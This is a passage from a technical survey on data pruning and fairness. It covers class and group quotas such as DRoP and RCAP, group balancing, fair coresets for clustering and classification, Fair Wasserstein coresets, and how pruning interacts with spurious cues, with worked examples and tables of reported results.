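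Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend that people without group labels keep the hardest examples, provided the subset is large enough for the model to perform about as well as, or better than, one trained on a random subset of the same size. Without group labels, that comparison has to rely on average accuracy, which can hide low accuracy on the worst group, as two of their own results show. On CivilComments, training on the hardest 60% of examples gives higher average accuracy than training on a random 60% (92.1% against 90.1%) but lower worst-group accuracy (55.4% against 72.4%). On CelebA, the hardest 40% also gives higher average accuracy than a random 40% (94.9% against 93.4%) but lower worst-group accuracy (38.3% against 58.9%).

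## How many examples should each class or group keep?

Equal class quotas stop pruning from deleting a whole class, but the model can still be much less accurate on some classes than on others. In the audit by Vysogorets and colleagues, a model trained on all of CIFAR-100, where every class is the same size, got only 35.8% right on its worst class. Their remedy, DRoP (distributionally robust pruning), gives harder classes larger quotas and picks the examples within each class at random.

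### Two classes of unequal difficulty

The theory behind DRoP starts with a toy problem. Each example is a single number, and each of the two classes follows a bell curve. The first class has its mean at −1 and a standard deviation (spread) of 0.5, and the second has its mean at 1 and a spread of 1. The classifier is a threshold t that assigns everything below it to the first class and everything above it to the second. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, the two error rates are

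R₀(t) = Φ((−1 − t) / 0.5) and R₁(t) = Φ(t − 1)

A model that minimises total mistakes puts the threshold where the two bell curves cross after each is scaled by its class's share of the training data. With equal shares, they cross at about −0.17, and the model misclassifies 4.8% of the first class and 12.1% of the second. The second class is harder because its wider spread puts more of it on the wrong side of the threshold.

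Worst-class error is lowest where the two error rates are equal, because moving the threshold in either direction makes one of them worse. With means μ and spreads σ, that point is

t = (μ₀σ₁ + μ₁σ₀) / (σ₀ + σ₁) = (−1 + 0.5) / 1.5 ≈ −0.33

Both classes then have an error rate of 9.1%. The average error over two equally common classes rises only from 8.5% to 9.1%. Vysogorets and colleagues prove that ordinary training finds this threshold when the class sizes are in the same ratio as the spreads, here 1:2, provided the means are far enough apart. If the spreads are equal, the best class sizes are equal too.

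The ratio alone is not enough, though. Suppose each class has 1,000 points, and two ways of pruning both leave close to a 1:2 ratio. The table counts the training mistakes each threshold would make.

| Points deleted | Mistakes at −0.17 | Mistakes at −0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 + 121 = 169 | 91 + 91 = 182 |
| Two thirds of the first class and one third of the second, at random | 16 + 81 = 97 | 30 + 61 = 91 |
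| Every point within 0.5 of its class mean | 48 + 121 = 169 | 91 + 91 = 182 |

Random deletion makes −0.33 the better threshold. Deleting the points near each mean removes 68% of the first class and 38% of the second, which leaves 317 and 617 points. But both thresholds classify all the deleted points correctly, so each still makes the same number of mistakes, and −0.17 is still the better threshold.

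Deleting points near the class means is a simple version of the cluster-distance pruning that Sorscher and colleagues used. In simulations with 400 points, Vysogorets and colleagues found that it barely moved the threshold, while randomly deleting points down to the same class sizes reduced worst-class error. This may explain why scores like GraNd rarely help the worst class. They tend to delete more from easy classes, which gets the proportions roughly right, but they delete the wrong examples.

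### From spreads to validation errors

The spread of a class inside a neural network is hard to measure, especially for small classes, so DRoP uses error rates instead. A preliminary model trains briefly on the full dataset, and its recall r_k on each class k is measured on a validation set, which is labelled data kept out of training. If d is the overall kept fraction, class k keeps the fraction

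d_k = d(1 − r_k) / Z, where Z = Σ (1 − r_k) N_k / N

N_k is the size of class k, N is the size of the dataset, and Z scales the kept fractions so that the total matches the target size. For example, three classes of 1,000 examples with recalls of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so Z is 0.267. If the dataset is pruned to half its size, the kept fractions are 0.1875, 0.375 and 0.9375, or about 188, 375 and 938 examples.

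With a larger budget, a quota can exceed the size of its class. Keeping 60% of the same data gives initial quotas of 225, 450 and 1,125. The third class has only 1,000 examples, so it keeps them all, and the algorithm divides the spare 125 places between the other two classes in proportion to their errors, raising their quotas to 267 and 533. It repeats this step until no quota exceeds its class size.

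Error rates are an imperfect substitute for spreads. Using them in the toy problem gives a ratio of about 1:2.5 instead of 1:2. At half the data, this moves the threshold to −0.39, and the first class becomes the worse one, with an error rate of 11.1%. That is better than the original 12.1% but worse than the optimum of 9.1%.

Quotas can also go wrong because measured recall is noisy. CIFAR-100 has about 50 validation images per class, so a class with a true recall of 50% could easily have a measured recall of 36% or 64%, which would change its quota by more than a quarter. If the preliminary model makes no validation errors on a class, the formula sets that class's quota to zero and deletes it entirely.

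### What DRoP gains and what it costs

The table shows worst-class accuracy (%) for models trained on random subsets with and without DRoP's quotas, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset and kept fraction | Random | Random with DRoP quotas | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 82.2 (91.7) | 84.9 (91.8) | 84.8 (92.8) |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 80.1 (89.6) | 85.9 (89.5) | |
| CIFAR-10, 30% | 75.5 (86.8) | 82.1 (86.5) | |
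| CIFAR-100, 80% | 33.0 (68.2) | 40.3 (68.0) | 35.8 (70.0) |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 30.1 (64.8) | 45.3 (63.7) | |
| CIFAR-100, 30% | 24.7 (59.1) | 34.3 (57.2) | |
| TinyImageNet, 80% | 17.3 (59.7) | 16.9 (58.1) | 17.8 (61.6) |
| TinyImageNet, 50% | 10.0 (53.6) | 20.0 (51.3) | |
| TinyImageNet, 30% | 8.7 (47.8) | 16.2 (45.8) | |

In the paper's headline result, training on half of CIFAR-100, chosen with quotas, raises worst-class accuracy from 35.8% with the full data to 45.4% (45.3% in the paper's table). Average accuracy falls by 6.3 points, slightly more than the "under 6%" in the paper's text. A random half without quotas loses 5.2 points, so most of the drop comes from having less data, and the quotas account for the other 1.1 points.

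DRoP beats plain random deletion on the worst class in eight of the nine rows when both keep the same fraction of the data, usually by a wide margin. The evidence that it beats the full dataset is weaker. With half the data, it does better than the full dataset on all three datasets, but by only one or two points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. With 30% of the data, it does worse on all three.

The quotas help much less when a difficulty score chooses the examples within each class. With half of CIFAR-100 kept, adding quotas to GraNd lowers worst-class accuracy from 31.7% to 30.1%, and adding them to forgetting leaves it at 34.0%. This fits the toy problem, where the right proportions helped only if examples were deleted at random.

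Another option is to keep all the data and give hard classes more weight. The CDB-W method multiplies the loss on each example by the current error rate of its class, so its weights follow the same proportions as DRoP's quotas. On the full CIFAR-100, it raised worst-class accuracy by 5.7 points, a little over half of what DRoP gained while training on half the data. When Vysogorets and colleagues pruned using EL2N scores from a model trained with CDB-W, they got some of the worst class inequality in their study. A likely reason is that such a model makes smaller errors on hard classes, so EL2N deletes more of their examples.

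DRoP was also tested on artificially long-tailed versions of TinyImageNet, with the largest class 2, 5 or 20 times the size of the smallest. It beat EL2N on both average and worst-class accuracy at all three levels of imbalance, and it almost always reduced inequality between classes compared with training on all the imbalanced data.

### Later tests and gentler quotas

Hassan and colleagues tested the same rule on six datasets, with less favourable results. They call it MetriQ, its name in an earlier workshop paper, *Towards Robust Data Pruning* (Vysogorets and Kempe, 2024). Training a stronger network on all of CIFAR-100 gave a worst-class accuracy of 55.0%. With these quotas, it was 54.0% on half the data and 11.0% on 10% of the data.

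On ImageNet, worst-class accuracy fell from 20.7% with the full data to zero at every fraction kept, including half, whereas Vysogorets and colleagues had reported an improvement. The drop could have happened because some classes were given a quota of zero. Hassan and colleagues trained a small classifier on the features of a powerful pretrained network, and its average accuracy was 84.5%, so some of the 1,000 classes may have had no validation errors and therefore received no quota. But three other methods also scored zero, so the setup may have played a part.

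Quotas helped most on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs whose 13 classes range from 381 to 196,613 images. With 10% of the data, DRoP's quotas gave a worst-class accuracy of 65.1%, close to the 69.7% from the full dataset. Drawing a new random 10% in each epoch gave a worst-class accuracy of less than 4%.

Hassan and colleagues propose RCAP, which uses gentler quotas. The number of examples it keeps from class j is proportional to √(p_j E_j), where p_j is the class's share of the data and E_j is its total loss in the previous epoch. They derive the square root by minimising a weighted sum of class losses under a fixed budget. The derivation holds each class's total loss constant while changing how many examples contribute to it, so the rule is better seen as a heuristic than an optimum.

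RCAP had the highest worst-class accuracy in every comparison, including 48.3% with 10% of CIFAR-100. But it selects a new subset in each epoch, favouring examples with a high loss, so the model can see far more than a tenth of the data over a full training run. Training this way saves computation but not storage, and the result doesn't show that a fixed tenth chosen with the same quotas would do as well.

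A third rule comes from Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning*. They assume that the error from representing class y with m_y examples shrinks in proportion to c_y / m_y^γ, where c_y measures the complexity of the class and γ is 1/2 for random sampling. The best allocation is then

m_y ∝ (c_y π_y)^(1/(1+γ))

where π_y is the weight that the evaluation gives to the class. With random sampling, the exponent is 2/3. The table applies the three rules to the earlier example of three classes, with error rates standing in for loss and complexity.

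| Rule | Recall 0.9 | Recall 0.8 | Recall 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Square root (RCAP) | 323 | 456 | 721 |
| Power of 2/3 (Zhao and colleagues) | 272 | 432 | 796 |
| Proportional to error (DRoP) | 188 | 375 | 938 |

All three rules give the hardest class the most examples, and some evidence supports unequal quotas. *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection for Vision Model Fine-tuning* (2025) compared equal and unequal quotas on CIFAR-10 using three selection methods, and equal quotas did worse with every method at every pruning rate. No study here compares the three rules on fixed subsets, so it remains unclear how much more harder classes should get.

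The weight π_y matters because the best subset depends on how the evaluation weights classes. In ShapeNet55, a dataset of three-dimensional object models used by Zhao and colleagues, the training classes range from 44 to 6,747 objects. Overall accuracy mostly reflects the common classes, while mean class accuracy weights every class equally. On a pruned ShapeNet55, a class-balanced loss raised mean class accuracy from 58.4% to 62.2% but lowered overall accuracy from 79.9% to 77.5%.

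Better training labels eased this conflict. When the new model learned from the probabilities predicted by a model trained on the full data, it reached 82.0% overall and 64.0% per class without rebalancing. Zhao and colleagues also keep a small minimum number of examples from each class before filling the remaining places. A similar minimum would prevent DRoP from deleting classes with perfect recall.

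### Cutting every group to the size of the smallest

Quotas can apply to groups as well as classes if the training data has group labels. Vysogorets and colleagues tried this with DRoP on Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy improved substantially. It was about the same as with methods that train on all the data, such as Just Train Twice, which trains a second model on a dataset with extra copies of the examples the first model got wrong. But DRoP used group labels for the training images, which Just Train Twice doesn't need.

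A simpler approach ignores difficulty and randomly cuts every group to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, this keeps 56 images from each of the four groups, or 224 of the 4,795. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares this approach with balancing only the classes, with reweighting (drawing from small groups more often), and with group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that puts more weight on the groups with the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) and the share of the data that remains after cutting the groups to equal size.

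| Dataset (share left by equal groups) | Full data | Equal classes | Equal groups | Groups reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (4.7%) | 85.5 | 82.4 | 89.1 | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| CelebA (3.4%) | 79.7 | 79.9 | 85.6 | 84.3 | 86.9 |
| CivilComments (18.9%) | 61.3 | 51.2 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 69.9 |
| MultiNLI (4.4%) | 67.6 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 69.6 | 78.0 |

Training on groups of equal size beat training on the full data on all four datasets, though by only 1.3 points on MultiNLI. It was also about seven times faster per epoch than group DRO.

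The gain on Waterbirds is 3.6 points because the ordinary model is already good. Sagawa and colleagues reported 60.0% worst-group accuracy for their ordinary model, but Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Using group labels to choose training settings can therefore raise worst-group accuracy more than balancing the training set does.

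Deleting examples and reweighting them give similar results in the table, but reweighting depends on stopping training early or on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With little of either, reweighting the groups lost 12 points on average, while deleting examples to make the groups equal in size lost 1.5. A linear model shows why. If some boundary separates the classes perfectly, long training on the usual loss leads to the boundary with the widest margin, whatever positive weights the examples have. Deleting examples can change that boundary by removing the ones that determine it. This may also partly explain why DRoP did better than CDB-W.

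Balancing groups wastes data when few examples contain the misleading cue, as in MultiNLI. Only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain a misleading negation word, so a model can't rely on these words for long and still has to learn what the sentences mean. Cutting the groups to equal size discards more than 95% of the examples that could teach the model this. Group DRO keeps those examples and scores nine points higher.

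Balancing only the classes by deleting examples can be worse than doing nothing, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against it. They suggest that random deletion within a class can remove too many members of a small group. On Waterbirds, equalizing the classes keeps all 1,113 waterbirds but cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. On CivilComments, this method loses ten points, while reweighting the classes, which discards nothing, gives 67.5%. The problem therefore seems to be the missing examples rather than the class proportions.

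### Why fewer majority examples can help

According to standard learning theory, discarding data should make a classifier worse, because the theory's guarantees weaken as the sample shrinks. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) use the widest-margin boundary to explain why discarding data can instead help the worst-performing group. In one dimension, this boundary lies halfway between the two closest points of opposite classes, so only the most extreme examples affect it, and a larger sample usually contains examples that are more extreme.

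Suppose two classes each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the training set has 10,000 examples of one and 100 of the other. On average, the most extreme of 10,000 points lies about 3.85 standard deviations from the mean, and the most extreme of 100 lies about 2.51. A boundary halfway between the two classes' closest points therefore shifts (3.85 − 2.51) / 2 = 0.67 standard deviations towards the small class, which raises that class's error rate. Deleting 9,900 examples of the large class removes the shift.

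The effect depends on the tails of the distribution. If the classes are uniform, their values have hard limits, so 100 points already come close to those limits and another 9,900 add almost nothing. With the same standard deviation, the shift is only about 0.02, and balancing makes no real difference.

If the classes are balanced but contain groups of different sizes, the boundary tilts instead of shifting. Chaudhuri and colleagues model this with one feature that indicates the class and another that indicates the group. When the tails are long enough, the boundary depends partly on the group feature, and equalizing group sizes reduces worst-group error. When there are no tails, the classifier learns to ignore the group feature even if the groups are very unequal.

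Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that a boundary can separate the training data perfectly, as large networks usually can, whereas in DRoP's toy problem the classes overlap and every mistake counts. They also give all classes or groups the same shape, which is why equal sizes are best in their model.

They then trained networks on Waterbirds and CelebA and retrained only the last layer on groups of equal size. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 36% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. On Waterbirds, both rose, worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% and average accuracy from 89% to 93%. The averages probably moved in opposite directions because in Waterbirds, but not in CelebA, the small groups make up a much larger share of the test set than of the training set.

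These gains are much larger than those of Idrissi and colleagues, mainly because the starting points are lower (36% on CelebA, compared with 79.7%). The networks had learned their features from all the data before the last layer was retrained, so the experiment doesn't show that a few thousand faces are enough to train a whole network. Plots of the main features show tails unlike those of a uniform distribution, which is compatible with the theory, but Chaudhuri and colleagues say only that the effect might contribute to the success of balancing.

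### Adding counterfactual text and pruning it

Text offers another way to balance groups, because a program can turn a sentence about a man into one about a woman by changing names, pronouns and words like "king". Adding such a counterfactual copy of every sentence, with the same label, teaches a model that gender should not affect the answer, but it doubles the dataset. Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, adapted EL2N to choose which copies to keep. Their gender-equity score is the distance between the model's outputs f for a sentence s and for its counterfactual s′:

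GE(s) = ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖₂

A high score means the prediction depends heavily on gender, and a sentence without gendered words scores zero. Like EL2N, the score needs only brief training (one epoch, averaged over five runs).

The method keeps a random 30 to 50% of the original sentences and adds up to half of the counterfactual ones, starting with the highest-scoring. The result is at most half the size of the fully augmented dataset. Zayed and colleagues tested it with the language models BERT and RoBERTa on one dataset of sexist tweets and two of toxic comments. On all three datasets, it scored better than full augmentation for demographic parity, equality of odds and equality of opportunity (which compares the genders only on comments that really are toxic or sexist). Adding the lowest-scoring counterfactuals instead gave the worst fairness of the pruning strategies they compared.

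Accuracy, measured by AUC (the probability that the model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one), fell by at most 3%, a limit set as a condition of the experiment. Zayed and colleagues tried 18 combinations of the two percentages and reported the one with the best demographic parity among those within the limit. Full augmentation had only one version, so the comparison somewhat favours pruning. They also measured fairness by swapping the gendered words in sentences made from templates. The training copies use the same kind of swap, so the results may overstate how evenly the model treats real comments about men and women.

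## What can a fair coreset guarantee?

Quotas set how many examples each class or group keeps, but those examples can still represent the group poorly. Coreset theory provides proofs of how closely a small subset can approximate the full data, and several researchers have extended these proofs to groups.

### The classical guarantee

Let P be the full dataset, S a small weighted subset, and C a candidate solution to some problem. S is an ε-coreset if

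(1 − ε) · cost(P, C) ≤ cost(S, C) ≤ (1 + ε) · cost(P, C) for every C

In k-means clustering, C is a set of k centres, and the cost is the sum of the squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. In k-median clustering, the distances are not squared. Because the inequality holds for every C, the best solution for the coreset is nearly optimal for the full data. With ε = 0.05, its cost on the full data is at most 1.05/0.95 ≈ 1.11 times the lowest possible.

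Small uniform random samples can fail this test. *The Power of Uniform Sampling for Coresets* (Braverman, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of n points at 0 and one point at 1. With one centre at 0, the entire cost comes from the point at 1, which a small sample will probably miss. The usual remedy is sensitivity sampling, which draws each point with probability proportional to the largest share of the cost it can have under any candidate solution. That share is 100% for the point at 1 and 1/n for each of the others, so every draw has a 50% chance of picking the point at 1. Weights then correct for the uneven sampling.

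The classical guarantee therefore protects a small group that lies far from everyone else, but not one whose members are mixed in with the majority. Suppose a dataset describes 1,000 people by a single number. In the majority, 475 people are at −1 and 475 at +1, and a small group of 50 people are all at +1. Take two members of the majority as the coreset, one at −1 and one at +1, each with a weight of 500. For a single centre c, the two costs are

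full data: 475(c + 1)² + 525(c − 1)²; coreset: 500(c + 1)² + 500(c − 1)²

The coreset's cost is between 0.952 and 1.053 times the true cost for any centre, so these two points satisfy the guarantee with ε = 0.053. Yet the coreset contains nobody from the small group. Moving the centre from −1 to +1 lowers that group's average cost from 4 to 0, while the coreset's average cost stays at 2.

### Coresets for fair clustering

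Fair clustering requires every cluster to have roughly the same mix of groups as the whole dataset. Huang, Jiang and Vishnoi (2019), in *Coresets for Clustering with Fairness Constraints*, give the example of a job site that recommends high-salary jobs to one cluster of users. If few women are in that cluster, few women will see those jobs. If ξ is a group's share of the dataset, the constraint is

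α · ξ ≤ the group's share of each cluster ≤ β · ξ

With α = 0.8 and β = 1.25, a group that makes up 5% of the data must make up between 4% and 6.25% of every cluster. Meeting these limits requires assigning some points to a cluster whose centre is not the nearest.

*Fair Coresets and Streaming Algorithms for Fair k-means* (Schmidt, Schwiegelshohn and Sohler, 2018) showed that the classical definition of a coreset fails for fair clustering, even if the cost is defined as that of the best fair clustering, because two valid coresets can combine into an invalid one. Suppose one dataset has four blue points on the left and four red points far away on the right. Fair clusters have to span the gap, so the cost is very large, and merging the four points on each side into one barely changes it. The same is true of a second dataset with the colours swapped. When the two datasets are combined, each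 side has both colours, so fair clusters no longer have to span the gap and the cost falls to almost nothing. The errors from merging are now large relative to the cost, so the combined coreset is invalid. This is a problem for anyone who processes a large dataset in pieces.

Schmidt and colleagues' stronger definition uses a table that gives the exact number of points of each colour in each cluster. The coreset must preserve the cost to within a factor of 1 ± ε for every set of centres and every such table. Any rule about group proportions determines which tables are allowed, so one coreset works for all such rules, including rules chosen later.

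To build the coreset, an algorithm moves nearby points to shared locations and keeps one weighted point per demographic group at each location. If 60 men and 3 women are moved to the same location, the coreset has a man with weight 60 and a woman with weight 3, where a classical coreset would have one point with weight 63. This multiplies the coreset's size by at most the number of groups and keeps group totals exact. Schmidt and colleagues tested it on samples of 500 to 5,000 records from three datasets: Adult (US census records), Bank (a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign) and Diabetes (patient records). Clustering the coreset instead of the full sample changed the value of the clustering objective by at most 3.5%.

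Huang and colleagues allow people to belong to several groups at once, such as one defined by sex and another by marital status. They split the data by combination of groups, build a coreset for each combination, and prove that the union of these coresets is a coreset for the whole dataset. Each combination's own cost is also accurate to within ε, which the definition doesn't require. The two-point coreset in the earlier example would not meet this stronger condition.

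Within each combination, the k-median algorithm finds approximate cluster centres, draws lines outwards from them, and projects every point onto the nearest line. It then groups neighbouring points along each line into batches, closing each batch before its total error exceeds a small threshold. Each batch is replaced by one point at its mean, weighted by the number of points in the batch. In ordinary clustering, the points assigned to each centre form one unbroken stretch of a line, which limits how many batches contain points from two clusters. Fairness constraints can break up these stretches, but Huang and colleagues prove that some optimal fair k-median clustering has at most 2k − 1 stretches, so the total error stays within the guarantee.

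The bound on the coreset's size contains the factor ε^(−d), where d is the number of features. The Diabetes dataset has 29 features, so with ε = 0.1 this factor is 10²⁹. In practice, Huang and colleagues used only as many lines as the data needed, and the coresets were far smaller than the bound.

### Comparison with uniform sampling

The table shows the percentage error in fair clustering cost for the coresets of Huang and colleagues and for uniform samples of the same size, with the number of points in brackets. Each figure is the largest error over 500 random choices of three centres and a group mix, so the true worst case could be higher.

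| Dataset and cost | Coreset, ε = 10% | Uniform | Coreset, ε = 40% | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, k-median | 2.36 (262) | 12.28 | 8.52 (139) | 31.96 |
| Adult, k-means | 0.28 (880) | 10.63 | 2.20 (433) | 48.10 |
| Bank, k-median | 1.45 (2,393) | 5.32 | 5.35 (293) | 10.53 |
| Bank, k-means | 2.85 (409) | 30.68 | 2.30 (194) | 33.42 |
| Diabetes, k-median | 0.55 (85,822) | 6.38 | 5.33 (2,949) | 3.67 |
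| Diabetes, k-means | 4.39 (50,163) | 1.91 | 13.95 (775) | 10.92 |

Huang and colleagues drew the uniform samples separately from each combination of groups, so these samples already had group quotas. The differences between them and the coreset therefore show what careful selection adds. On Adult and Bank, the coreset had the lower error at all seven values of ε tested.

On Diabetes, uniform sampling had lower error than the coreset at three of the seven values of ε for k-median (30%, 35% and 40%). For k-means, it had lower error at all but ε = 15%, where the coreset's error was 7.99% and the uniform sample's was 10.74%. The k-median coreset also saved little space at the strictest setting, keeping 85,822 of about 100,000 records.

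Huang and colleagues suggest that uniform sampling benefited from the split into 20 combinations of sex and age, which had already sorted the patients well. When they split the patients by sex alone, uniform sampling no longer had the lower error, even on Diabetes. Uniform sampling is also less predictable. On a fourth dataset, Athlete, a uniform sample of 83 points had a k-means error of 152%, compared with 13% for the coreset.

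In a smaller test, *Relative Error Fair Clustering in the Weak-Strong Oracle Model* (2025) reduced Adult and a credit-card default dataset to about 2,000 records each. A fair coreset of 100 points had lower error than 100 uniformly chosen points for every number of clusters tried.

Braverman and colleagues later proved that uniform sampling can produce fair coresets if the data is first divided into rings around approximate cluster centres. Within a ring, no point is more than twice as far from the centre as any other, so no single point can dominate the clustering cost. The coreset's size does not depend on the number of records and avoids the factor ε^(−d). *Improved Coresets for Clustering with Capacity and Fairness Constraints* (Huang, Lu and Wu, 2023) reduced the size further. The ring idea may also explain why uniform sampling sometimes still performed best on Diabetes after Huang,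 Jiang and Vishnoi rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. They suggest that the rescaled records lie at similar distances from a common centre, which would make the data close to a single ring.

### A bound on each group's error

Bukkapatnam, Karuturi and colleagues, in *FairCore*, apply the idea to training classifiers. Their abstract on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, states the theorems without proofs. The first says that if a coreset of m examples is chosen to approximate the loss on the whole dataset, the excess error on group j is at least of the order of

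σ_j² · ρ_j / m, where ρ_j = n / n_j

n is the size of the dataset, n_j is the size of the group, and σ_j² presumably measures noise in the group's data. ρ_j is 20 for a group that makes up 5% of the data and 2 for one that makes up half. With equal noise, the bound is ten times higher for the smaller group.

The bound for group j is the noise divided by m/ρ_j, the number of members the group has in a coreset with the same group mix as the full data. Such a coreset with 1,000 examples would include 50 from the smaller group and 500 from the larger. The error of an ordinary average behaves the same way. The bound is probably a worst case, since a model can also learn about a small group from the majority if the same patterns hold for both.

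FairCore selects a coreset that approximates the loss on every group to within δ. The coreset's size is on the order of G · d / δ² times a logarithmic factor, where G is the number of groups and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the model class is. With two groups and δ = 0.1, G · d / δ² is 20,200 for a linear classifier with 100 features (VC dimension 101). For a neural network with a VC dimension of one million, it is 200 million, which is more examples than most training sets contain.

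Bukkapatnam and colleagues tested the method on AmericasNLP, MasakhaNER 2.0 and IndicGLUE, three multilingual text benchmarks from the Global South. With 10% of the data kept, worst-group accuracy was up to 14.2 points higher than with random sampling and up to 6.5 points higher than with GradMatch, the strongest competing method. The abstract doesn't mention a comparison with randomly sampling equal numbers from each group, which is a strong method on Waterbirds.

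It also reports no statistically significant loss of average accuracy over five training runs. With five paired runs, however, a loss is significant only if it is at least about 1.24 times the standard deviation of the paired differences, so the test could miss a modest loss.

### Fair Wasserstein coresets

A coreset that accurately represents every group also preserves any unfairness in the full data. *Fair Wasserstein Coresets* (Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2023) therefore changes the data while shrinking it. The method creates weighted artificial records, so it resembles distillation, but unlike most distillation methods it doesn't match training signals.

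The method keeps the new records close to the originals in Wasserstein distance. If you picture each dataset as a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far. For a given neural network of a simple type, the average outputs on two datasets differ by at most a constant times this distance.

The fairness constraint is a form of demographic parity. For every outcome y and group a,

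|P(y | a) / P(y) − 1| ≤ ε

where P(y | a) is the weighted share of the group's new records with outcome y, and P(y) is the share of all the original records with that outcome. If a bank approved 40% of all applicants and ε is 0.1, the approval rate in the new data must be between 36% and 44% for every group.

The algorithm first gives each new record a group and an outcome, in about the same proportions as in the original data. These stay fixed, while the other features and the weights can change. It then repeats two steps:

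1. With the new records in place, find the cheapest way to move the weight of the original records onto them while satisfying the fairness constraint.
2. Move each new record to the average (or the median, depending on the distance measure) of the original records that sent weight to it.

The algorithm stops when the cost no longer falls, and each record's final weight is the amount it has received. Without the fairness constraint, the algorithm is almost the same as standard k-means or k-median clustering. Like those methods, it can stop at a suboptimal solution.

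Suppose the bank approved 30 of 60 men and 10 of 40 women. To give both groups the overall approval rate of 40%, the new data could give approved men a total weight of 24 and approved women a total weight of 16. One way is to move the weight of six rejected women onto records of approved women, and the weight of six approved men onto records of rejected men, which amounts to changing some of the labels. The new data then can't match the original exactly, however many records it contains.

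Xiong and colleagues trained small neural networks on these coresets for four datasets. The table shows the demographic parity difference between two groups, with AUC in brackets. For the "corrected" column, they applied an existing fairness method to the uniform sample before training.

| Dataset | Uniform sample | Uniform, corrected | Fair Wasserstein, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.12 (0.71) | 0.04 (0.68) | 0.02 (0.67) |
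| German Credit | 0.07 (0.69) | 0.03 (0.68) | 0.03 (0.67) |
| Communities and Crime | 0.45 (0.89) | 0.29 (0.88) | 0.13 (0.83) |
| Drug use | 0.14 (0.78) | 0.06 (0.79) | 0.05 (0.79) |

Fair Wasserstein coresets improve most clearly on the corrected sample in Communities and Crime, where the groups are US communities with larger and smaller Black populations. Even there, a corrected version of k-medoids, another method, did about as well, with a difference of 0.12 and an AUC of 0.85. Across all four datasets and all the competing methods, fair Wasserstein coresets reduced the difference by 53% on average, but by only 18% when the competitors were also corrected, so most of the advantage comes from taking fairness into account at all.

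The results on Adult and German Credit are weak evidence because some of the networks made the same prediction for everyone, which leaves no demographic disparity but makes those networks useless.

Adding the new records to the original training data, instead of replacing the original data with them, had little effect on fairness. On Communities and Crime, the difference fell only from 0.45 to between 0.43 and 0.44.

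Xiong and colleagues also gave GPT-4 sixteen of the artificial records as examples in its prompt and asked it to predict the incomes of 200 people from Adult. The difference between men and women fell from 0.42 with no examples to 0.27, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 65.2%. Sixteen ordinary examples with balanced groups gave a difference of 0.33 and an accuracy of 74.4%.

### What the proofs do not cover

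Fair training data does not guarantee a fair model. With ε = 0.01, the two groups in the Communities and Crime coreset had almost identical outcome rates, yet the trained network's predictions differed between the groups by 13 percentage points. The constraint applies to the outcomes in the coreset, but the network predicts from features that still differ between groups in the test data. Xiong and colleagues leave open the theoretical link between ε and the trained model's fairness.

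The results also depend on the fairness measure. Fair Wasserstein coresets gave some of the best available trade-offs between AUC and demographic parity on all four datasets, but they did less well on equalized odds, and on the drug-use data other methods beat them at every value of ε.

For simpler models, a proof can cover the trained model itself. *On Coresets for Fair Regression and Individually Fair Clustering* (2022) gives coresets for regression under demographic parity that preserve the loss to within a relative error and the fairness constraint to within a small additive error. A guarantee that holds for every candidate model also holds for the one that training selects, but only on the data used to build the coreset.

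Moslemi and colleagues note that guarantees are much harder to obtain for deep networks. Some selection methods for large models come with narrower guarantees. *UniPROT*, which picks equally weighted examples to match a dataset, proves that its fast algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible matching score. In tests, the method improved the representation of minority classes, but the proof does not bound a trained network's error on any group.

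The fair coresets described here also need group labels. A coreset built for sex and marital status gives no guarantee for age groups, and adding more attributes makes it larger. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, two attributes produced 14 combinations on Adult and 20 on Diabetes, and each combination needed its own coreset.

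## Can pruning remove a misleading cue when group labels are missing?

Group quotas and fair coresets only work if someone has recorded which group each example belongs to, and nobody can do that for a misleading cue they haven't noticed. In Waterbirds, 95% of each class has the expected background, so the cue is fairly obvious. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, study a less obvious one. They train a classifier to sort CelebA faces into male and female, using data in which 10% of the male images and none of the female images show eyeglasses. When the training data contains no glasses at all, the model does well on women who wear them, but adding just a few men with glasses sharply lowers its accuracy on those women.

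A strong cue affects the difficulty scores because a preliminary model makes large errors on bias-conflicting examples, but a weak cue barely changes them. Mulchandani and Kim found that images of men with glasses were spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest, and existing detection methods could not identify them even when half of the men wore glasses.

### Which images teach the model a rare cue

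To see where the reliance comes from, Mulchandani and Kim first trained a model on ordinary CIFAR-10 and used its errors after ten epochs to measure how hard each image's content (what the picture shows) was. They then drew a vertical line through the middle of 100 training images from one class, or 2% of that class. Finally, they drew the same line on every test image of another class and counted how many a model trained with the altered images assigned to the first class.

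The model misclassified almost none of the test images when the line was in the 100 easiest images, but almost all of them when it was in the 100 hardest.

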